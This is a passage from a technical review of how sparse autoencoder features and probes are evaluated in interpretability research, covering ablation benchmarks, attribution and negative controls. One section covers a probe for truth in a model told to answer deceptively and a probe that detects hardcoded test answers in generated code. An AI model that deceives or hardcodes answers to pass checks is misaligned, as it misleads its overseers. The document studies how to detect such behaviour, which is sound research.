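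**Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) requires no biased data. It trains one probe per class and removes the features most relevant to one class. The result for that class is the loss of accuracy in its own probe minus the average loss in the other probes. For example, if removing the nurse features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average, the result for nurses is 0.18.

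Both scores use stored activations without running the rest of the language model, so they test what probes rely on. SHIFT also lets the model's later layers respond to the edit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses both scores, and adds the reconstruction error back so that the edit affects only the chosen features.

Karvonen and colleagues removed between 5 and 500 features at a time. On Gemma-2-2B, most kinds of SAE got worse SCR scores as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. A larger dictionary may split a concept over more features, so removing a fixed number of them eliminates less of the concept. But the decline persisted across different numbers of removals, so they suspect that larger dictionaries also isolate concepts less cleanly. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality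 and mostly improved with size.

Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, later advised against using either score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports running the tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, but two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that less training is better.

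Chanin also tested SCR on artificial activations with known features. With ten features removed, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary, possibly because a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the unwanted cue, so removing nine more may damage unrelated information. The correlation between SCR and how well an SAE matched the true features was 0.65 with ten features removed, but −0.64 with 500.

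These results concern using ablation to rank whole SAEs, and they do not show that removing a feature is a bad test of that feature. They do suggest repeating such tests with several seeds and reporting the effect for feature sets of different sizes, because a single measurement at one set size can be misleading.

### An aircraft classifier

Blurring part of an image and removing an SAE feature can give very different results. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared the two in an image classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer represents each image as a grid of 49 locations, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations at these locations.

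Sharma chose eight easily interpreted features, such as those for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Each was tested on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly. The table gives average results. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

| Intervention | Drop in correct class's logit | Drop in margin | Predictions flipped |
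|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the chosen patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the chosen patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |

The features clearly marked parts of the image that mattered, but suppressing them hardly affected the classifier, with a drop of just 0.007. One reason is that the classifier averages the 49 locations right after this layer, so removing a feature at one location changes the average by only a forty-ninth of the feature's value there. Suppressing a feature at every location is a fairer test, and the effect was 14 times as large, though still small.

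The lack of flips is not very informative either. Blurring the larger region reduced the margin by 4.9 on average but left 78% of predictions unchanged, so most images probably had large margins. Suppressing a feature everywhere reduced the margin by just 0.113, which could flip only a very close decision.

The eight features are unlikely to be completely irrelevant, because suppressing each one everywhere lowered the correct class's logit, by between 0.012 and 0.237. The largest drop came from a feature for the area around the wings and engines, and its 50 strongest patches all showed Boeing 747s. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, but Sharma did not match them to the eight for activity, so some may not have been firing. Sharma picked the eight by appearance from a list ranked by activation, so the study does not test whether attribution finds features with larger effects.

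Sharma favors redundancy as the explanation, meaning that the classifier combines evidence from many features and locations, and the blurring results are consistent with this. Blurring one patch lowered the feature's value there by 0.310, which is at most a fifth of its average value, yet lowered the logit by 0.478. Removing the feature there completely lowered the logit by only 0.007. Almost all of the blur's effect must therefore have come through other features, other locations or the reconstruction error. But this does not show that the other features are duplicates, because blurring a patch also destroys everything else in it. Removing groups of related features, which Sharma suggests for future work, would test for redundancy directly.

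Reconstruction error is harder to rule out. The SAE explained 99.8% of the variance, but even a small error can contain evidence that the classifier uses. Sharma compared each suppression with an unedited reconstruction. This separates the effect of the edit from general damage, but any evidence the SAE lost is missing from both. The difference between the original logit and the reconstruction's logit would show how much was lost.

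Single features can have larger effects in smaller dictionaries. Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from each of seven language models fine-tuned or prompted to classify text. Removing one concept from a standard SAE flipped between 2% and 16% of the decisions on texts where it was active, depending on the model. For their own SAE, trained together with a classifier, the range was 10% to 18%. However, they set all of its features outside the chosen 20 to zero, so no duplicate among those features could make up for the removed one. For HI-Concept, a method that trains concepts to affect the output, the range was 7% to 34%, but its concepts were less coherent.

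Removing a single feature can also help a large image model distinguish real objects from spurious cues. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each class, they used attribution to find influential features in one image, then identified and removed the one for the cue. They then measured how well the class's logit separated images of the real object from images that contained only the cue. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses the whole training set for each class reached an AUROC of 0.917.

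The difference from the aircraft study may come partly from how Kim and colleagues chose their features and partly from the test itself. An image with graffiti and no freight car has no wheels or containers to keep the logit high once the graffiti feature is removed. The AUROC is also sensitive to small changes in the order of the logits, even when no prediction flips.

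## How well weights and mean differences predict interventions

Testing thousands of features by ablation takes thousands of model runs, so researchers usually rank features first and intervene only on the best candidates. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) notes that, for steering, many rank features by how much their values differ between texts with and without the target behaviour. They assume that a feature with a large class difference, or a large probe weight, will also change the model's output when they edit it. This may not hold when the model makes the decision and the probe only reads its activations.

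### Amnesic probing

The problem predates SAEs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the grammatical information that linear probes find in its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then projected out the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class, then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

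Without any edit, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The words were visible in the input, which explains the high figure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
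| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% expected from always guessing the most common class, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing a property hurt predictions. But with only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general.

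The sizes of the drops are also hard to compare. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. The drops also depend on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

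Amnesic probing removes every direction that linearly predicts a property, along with anything correlated with it. It can show that a model uses some of this information, but not which SAE feature matters or how much a particular edit will change the output.

### What observed data cannot determine

Guo and colleagues study the effect of a specific edit. Let H be the activation, F(H) the model's output (such as the log-probability of the correct answer), and Δ(H) the vector that the intervention adds to the activation. The **intervention attribution** is

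α = average of Δ(H)·∇F(H)

where ∇F is the gradient. This is the first-order attribution introduced for single decisions, averaged over prompts.

A probe gives another prediction for the same edit. Regress the model's output on a feature's score d·h, where d is the feature's decoder direction and h is the activation at the last token. If the slope is β and the edit raises the score by u on average, the **probe-implied change** is

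ρ = βu

Steering by one unit at the last token makes u equal to 1, so the prediction is β. Guo and colleagues fit this probe to the model's own output instead of human labels, so a mismatch cannot come from labels that the model does not use. For a binary target, β is the difference between the score's class means times π(1 − π), divided by the score's variance. The comparison therefore also covers mean differences, once we convert them into a predicted change.

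Suppose we observe two prompts with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. The function F(x) = x₁ fits these observations, but so does F(x) = x₁ + tx₂ for any number t, because x₂ is zero in both prompts. Adding 1 to x₂ changes the output by t, which could be 5, 0 or −5. We can't determine t from correlations, class differences, rank tests or probe weights, because they depend only on the observations, which are the same for every t.

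The general argument works the same way. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and one observed activation x*. The function

F(x) + ζ·(x − x*)

equals F(x) on all the data, but it shifts the average effect of an edit by ζ·ū, where ū is the mean edit. If ū does not lie entirely within V, some choice of ζ gives the effect any size and either sign. Limiting how sharply the model's gradient may change does not help, because the added term has a constant gradient.

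In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group of test prompts with the same task, answer and length contained at most 11 prompts. The differences between their activations therefore spanned at most ten dimensions, while the activation at a single position has 768 to 4,096 entries. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the space spanned by these differences.

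That figure partly reflects the small groups. With many varied prompts, V may fill the whole space, in which case the proof doesn't apply. The proof also treats every function we get by adding a linear term as a possible model. Someone with good reason to exclude most of these functions could learn more from the same data. Researchers who can run the network don't need to exclude any of them, because they can compute the gradient directly.

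### Three sources of the gap

The probe-implied change can be wrong even when the data vary in every relevant direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the model's output depends only on the second, so F(x) = x₂. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, so the probe implies that raising that coordinate by 1 raises the output by 1. The actual effect is 0, because the edit changes the first coordinate alone, while in the data the two always change together.

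Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions always splits into three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The example above is a case of c, the **omitted-variable term**. This term compares the probe's activation pattern (how all coordinates move with the probe's score) to how the edit moves those coordinates. Feature splitting can make the two differ, and so can an edit at token positions that the probe does not read.

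The **Stein residual**, s, compares the regression slope across prompts with the model's average gradient. For example, if the activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability and F(x) = x³, the outputs are −1 and 1, so the slope is 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points.

The **edit-gradient covariance**, e, matters when the edit varies across prompts, as in ablation. If a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and F(x) = x²/4, the outputs are 0 and 1, so the probe's slope is 0.5. Setting the feature to zero lowers the feature by 1 on average, so the probe implies an average output change of −0.5. The gradient is x/2, so the first-order effect is 0 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, or −1 on average.

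The table adds the effect of making the whole edit, which we can calculate directly in such simple cases.

| Source of the gap | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | First-order effect | Effect of the whole edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

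In the last row, the probe predicts the effect of the ablation exactly, while the first-order estimate is twice the actual effect. The identity measures how far a probe is from the gradient's prediction, so a gap does not by itself show that the probe is wrong about a large edit, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected most of their features with FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between features but uses only observed data.

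In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that FDFI ranks first raises this probability to 35.3%, while removing the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 40.3%, even though the first edit is four times as large. The gradient predicts both results well. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the difference.

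The next table gives the main results. The first numeric column covers steering by one unit at the last token. The other columns cover removing single features at every position except the first token, and their errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Median size of attribution relative to β | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
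|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores below chance on signs, but the scoring rule counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% of the selected features were never active at the last token but had a noticeable first-order effect through other positions.

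Averaging the feature's score over all prompt positions mostly fixed this problem, but the resulting probes still typically predicted changes 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution. The predictions had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

Random error in the small groups could also inflate β, so Guo and colleagues simulated a case in which β truly equals the attribution and the estimates differ only because of noise. The median ratio would then be 7% to 23%, so noise cannot explain the observed 3% to 5%. Individual gaps are less certain, since only 227 of 756 were significant. Overall, opposite signs were no more common than noise alone would produce, but 27 of the 141 cases where both numbers differed significantly from zero had opposite signs.

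For features with the largest probe coefficients, β was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. The attribution matched that effect almost exactly and had the right sign in all 380 cases. This mostly confirms that the gradient was computed correctly, because a gradient describes small steps by definition and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

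Attribution predicts the effects of larger steering steps less accurately. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI-selected features by the highest value each feature reached in the test data, the attribution was off by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. With steps five times as large, it was off by more than half in 65% to 74% of cases. These larger steps changed the model's top answer token 30% to 68% of the time, so attribution is least reliable when steering has the most visible effects.

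The ranking is also worse. For the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two candidate features, the table shows how often each score's top-ranked feature was the one that changed the output most when steered. Choosing at random would pick that feature about 3.3 times.

| Ranked by | One standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 18 | 10 |
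| Probe coefficient | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| FDFI | 4 | 5 | 2 |

### Choosing sets of features

Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing up to ten features to remove together. They used four-fifths of the prompts to choose the attribution sets and measured the effect of removal on the rest. The advantage in the table is the attribution set's average effect minus the other set's, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

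| Compared with features chosen by | Average advantage of attribution | Advantage in Gemma-2-2B | Combinations won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 0.51 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.37 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 0.28 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of means | 0.72 | −0.005 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | −0.21 | 23 of 28 |

The last two rows are the exceptions. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means did as well as attribution, and FDFI did better. Attribution's advantage over the difference of means is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons, and its advantage over FDFI is not significant even without the correction. Gemma-2-9B also contributes most to the averages. Attribution's advantage over the difference of means was 1.8 in that model, compared with about 0.3 or less in the others.

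The difference of means probably does better than the other simple scores because it favours features with large values, and setting those to zero changes the activation more. An unscaled probe coefficient has the opposite bias. It can be very large for a feature that hardly varies, and removing the ten features with the largest coefficients had almost no effect in any model. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because correlation does not depend on it and did almost as badly as the probe coefficients.

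The comparison favours attribution in one respect, because only attribution chooses its sets to maximise the predicted size of the effect that the test measures. Guo and colleagues also planned this comparison after seeing their aggregate results. A large effect on the answer's log-probability is also not necessarily useful, since someone who wants to suppress one behaviour may prefer a smaller, more specific change.

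### Features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, with "True" or "False". The probe's direction is close to the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, with an adjustment for negated sentences. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98.

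Two rankings of the same 16,384 SAE features shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. One ranking used the absolute value of each feature's induced weight. The other used the average absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's value. The overlap is well above the 0.02 and 2.4 features expected by chance, but the two lists are still mostly different.

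The researchers then removed features from the model's activations at the last token. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In every case, the model still answered "True" or "False".

The 27% flip rate comes from a set of 54 features. With 126 shared features, the rate fell to 10%, because some of the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The gap also narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and probe-only features still flipped 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for random features.

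In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The shared features seem to contribute to answering "True" regardless of the statement.

Another comparison used sets of 16 features. One set came from a mask, a list of weights between 0 and 1 trained to reproduce the probe's score from a few features. The mask accounts for how strongly each feature fires.

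| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features with the largest induced weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the mask's 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. This weakens the paper's title as a general claim. The mask gave the most effective set using only the probe's direction and the feature values, without any gradient of the model's output. The induced weights failed because they don't reflect whether a feature is active, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

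The poor result for gradients does not contradict Guo and colleagues, because Tiwari and colleagues used the gradient alone, while the intervention attribution multiplies it by the size of the edit. Like the induced weights, the gradient alone leaves out the feature's activation, which a score for ablation has to include according to both studies.

Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly by their gradients on the same output they then measured, and they excluded features with the largest gradients from the probe-only set. This makes the result of their main comparison, between shared and probe-only features, less surprising. However, gradients alone did no better than induced weights, so the gradient ranking alone does not explain the shared set's advantage.

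The main results come from one probe, one layer and one SAE, and two probes left out of the main analysis suggest that the results depend heavily on that choice. One was a logistic regression with at least 98% training accuracy at every penalty strength tested. As the penalty changed, the overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalised version (the number of shared features divided by the number in either list) fell from 0.62 to 0.07. The other probe detected hardcoded answers in code written by Qwen3-8B, and 74% of its score came from the SAE's reconstruction error. Removing the features most aligned with that probe flipped about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original ones.

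### Evidence from other interventions

A feature can be useless for ablation and still work for steering, because steering adds its decoder direction even when the feature is inactive. This may explain why other work reports better results for probe directions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice for steering. Features whose directions were similar to the probe's tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, so a statistical ranking can miss useful features that are similar to those it ranks highly.

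Two studies report that differences in activation predict the direction of steering effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images so that a driving model would stop, and recorded how much each feature's value changed. Among the most responsive features, steering with those that rose tended to increase braking. Comparing an image with an edited copy of itself removes most confounding, so this result supports the use of differences between matched inputs more strongly than differences between two loosely matched classes.

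*ScopeSAE* (2026) selected features that fired differently on helpful and harmful responses. Amplifying or suppressing these features shifted the model's outputs in the expected direction. This supports using class differences to find features that influence outputs, but doesn't establish that the features with the largest differences have the strongest effects.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with multiple-choice questions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, they used eight datasets to look for features behind wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models. They shortlisted features by their weights in probes that predicted errors and related measures, such as the model's uncertainty. They then excluded features that mainly tracked the prompt's format or the order of the answers. Of the rest, they kept those whose decoder directions pointed clearly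 towards or away from the correct answer.

When the researchers edited features in the question or the answer options, the selected features shifted the model's preference more than random active features did. Editing them also corrected more wrong answers, although answers rarely changed. Edits at the last token showed no such advantage, and the direction of a feature's effect could change when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. Probe weights therefore helped to find features with some influence, but not to correct errors reliably.

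Redundancy may also explain some null results from ablation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be linked to it. The study therefore steered in both directions and required an effect to hold at two sampling temperatures.

Steering can also give a false null result. Bal initially assumed that every matched feature pointed the same way as its concept, but one pointed the opposite way. Raising its value pushed the output into the negative range, which the model cuts off, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Correcting the sign fixed the problem.

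### Class differences as a first screen

Guo and colleagues still recommend observational scores for finding candidates. A difference of means requires only stored activations and labels, and we can score every feature for every label in one pass through a table. An attribution requires access to the model's gradients and a numerical output to differentiate, and we must recompute it for each new output.

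A class-difference screen saves only a modest amount of compute for anyone who can run the model, since each analysis by Guo and colleagues took at most about two GPU-hours per model. The screen is therefore most useful when only stored activations are available, or when researchers are studying many behaviours and have not yet chosen an output to measure.

The main risk of such a screen is discarding features that matter, because later tests only examine the features it keeps. A screen based on the last token misses features that act only at earlier positions. A class difference is zero for every feature when both classes contain the same prompts, as in OpenAI's comparison of good and bad completions. We can reduce this risk by pooling over all the positions we plan to edit and adding the features with the largest attributions to the shortlist. The final test should use an edit of the size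 we intend to apply, because neither the class difference nor the gradient reliably predicts the effect of a large edit.

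## Negative controls and proven limits of attribution

Every feature ranking has a top entry, even if the data contain nothing to find. In a **negative control**, the researcher removes what the analysis is supposed to detect, such as the link between features and labels or the network's training, and then repeats the analysis. If the results barely change, the original results are not evidence of what was removed. Controls cannot catch every error, because two models can get the same attribution and still respond differently to the same change in input.

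### Shuffled labels

The simplest control gives each example the label of another example chosen at random. Any remaining success comes from chance or a mistake in the pipeline.

Shuffling the labels reliably detects leakage only if it happens before the first step that uses them. In the earlier table of 12,288 noise features, choosing 20 features using all 300 labels produced a held-out AUROC of 0.89. If we shuffle the labels and repeat every step, the AUROC is again about 0.89, which exposes the leak. If we instead keep the 20 chosen features and shuffle the labels only before fitting the probe, the AUROC falls to about 0.5, which makes the original result look convincing even though the features are noise.

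After many such reruns, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, averages ten shuffled runs. Ten runs are enough for a baseline, but they can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%. To test single features, we can record the highest score of any feature in each shuffled run and compare each feature's real score with these maxima. This accounts for the number of features and the correlations between them.

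If each restaurant's reviews share a label, shuffling labels among individual reviews is too lenient a control, because it breaks up blocks that exist in the real data. We should instead shuffle labels between restaurants, so that each restaurant's reviews still share one.

Passing this control does not rule out confounding, because shuffling breaks the label's link with review length as well as its link with complaints. Shuffling only among reviews of similar length preserves the link with length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only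 among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their success. However, the control probes reused the real probes' penalty strengths, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the **control task**, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Only a probe that recognises individual words can learn such tags. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task **selectivity**.

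| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the largest can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, a popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

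In the restaurant example, we could give each restaurant a random label and apply it to all its reviews. If a probe predicts these labels for new reviews of the same restaurants, it can recognise the restaurants, and its top-ranked features are probably names or signature dishes. With folds grouped by restaurant, no probe can learn to predict the held-out restaurants' labels, because those labels are random and never appear in training.

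*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, contrary to the assumption that it comes from the probe alone. When the researchers reset GPT-2's weights to random values, a neural probe's accuracy on the control task fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and logistic regression's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

The two controls can also rank probes in opposite orders. The paper's own method trains a prefix to the prompt so that GPT-2 itself predicts the tag. Its selectivity was 19.8, compared with 40.8 for logistic regression, which makes it look more prone to memorising. But on the network with random weights, it learned much less of the real task, with an accuracy of 13.1% compared with 38.8% for logistic regression.

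### Randomised weights

An attribution of the model's output should depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some maps stayed largely the same, so they could not explain what the network had learned, however plausible they looked. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) cites this result as a forerunner of the concerns it raises.

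Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the test's results were artefacts of the image tasks. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that randomising a network from the output downwards leaves lower-layer activations intact, so even a good explanation should change only partly.

Gradient × activation illustrates the second problem. Randomising the layers above the SAE changes the gradients but not the feature values. Every inactive feature keeps an attribution of zero, and a feature that fires at 10 will usually still outrank one that fires at 1. In a dictionary of 12,288 features with 50 active, 12,238 scores are zero both before and after randomisation. Comparing only the signed scores of active features is therefore better.

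Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a method that assigned random numbers to features would pass it.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The same idea applies to probes and SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes that reached 94% accuracy on the language model Pythia-1B and 84% on an untrained copy with random weights. An untrained network still passes on information about its input words, so the 94% should be compared with 84%, not with the 50% expected from random guessing.

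In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained networks. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and interpretability as SAEs from trained networks. Easily described features are therefore not evidence of anything the model has learned. Most of the supervised scores that Karvonen and colleagues tested did separate trained from untrained networks, but the targeted probe perturbation score was higher for the untrained network.

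In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary instead. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the encoder. Another fixes the encoder and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. The first row uses one type of SAE, and the other two rows use another.

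| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probe accuracy with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The single-feature probes used the feature with the largest difference of means. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The abstract's claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong for the other two rows. In those rows, the closest matches come from a milder baseline, which lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. At that limit, the direction has a learned component of length 0.6, so this baseline is far from random.

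Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. This suggests that SAEs may miss the features needed to monitor rare events, though the artificial features fired independently of each other, unlike real ones.

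We can apply this control to a ranking by scoring every feature of a random dictionary on the same labels. If the best SAE feature has a held-out AUROC of 0.82 and the best random one has 0.80, the 0.82 is little evidence that the SAE found a meaningful unit, although the feature still carries information about the label. Even if the SAE feature scores clearly higher, this comparison doesn't show whether the model uses it.

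### Knockoff features

Shuffled labels test whether a feature is related to the label at all. **Knockoffs** test whether it adds anything to the other features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies them to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M:

1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768.
2. Generate a knockoff of each feature from the feature values and random noise, without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
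3. Fit an L1-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 columns.
4. For each feature, subtract the absolute weight of its knockoff from its own absolute weight. Call the result W.
5. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the chosen false discovery rate.
6. Select the features with W ≥ t.

A feature that adds no information beyond the other features is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of features that score well below their knockoffs estimates how many of those scoring well above did so by chance. With a rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 features, which means that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less. At this rate, the procedure selects either at least ten features or none, so it suits long lists of features better than checks on a few suspected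 ones.

The guarantee is only approximate here. The knockoffs follow a Gaussian distribution, while SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero, so comparing a feature with its knockoff is not a fair comparison. The experiment also used only one random seed, and drawing new knockoffs could change which features are selected.

The paper overstates its result when it describes the 129 selected features as genuine and the rest as noise or spurious correlations. A suppressor can be selected because it improves the prediction, even though it carries no information about the label on its own. If two informative features are exact duplicates, the procedure may reject both because neither adds anything to the other. The paper also suggests that the features with the most negative W are misleading, but chance alone produces negative values.

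### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that correctly computed attributions can still be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. Their results cover methods with two properties:

- **Completeness**: the attributions of all features add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline.
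- **Linearity**: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. A model with one feature shows the problem. With a baseline of zero, completeness requires the attribution at z = 1 to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so all three functions in the table get the same attribution.

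| Output | Attribution at z = 1 | Effect of raising z slightly |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | Output rises |
| 2z up to z = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | None |
| 4z up to z = 0.5, then 3 − 2z | 1 | Output falls |

The general theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that we are asking about, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, for any two ways a model might behave within the range, there are two models that behave in these ways and get the same attribution. So no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than guessing.

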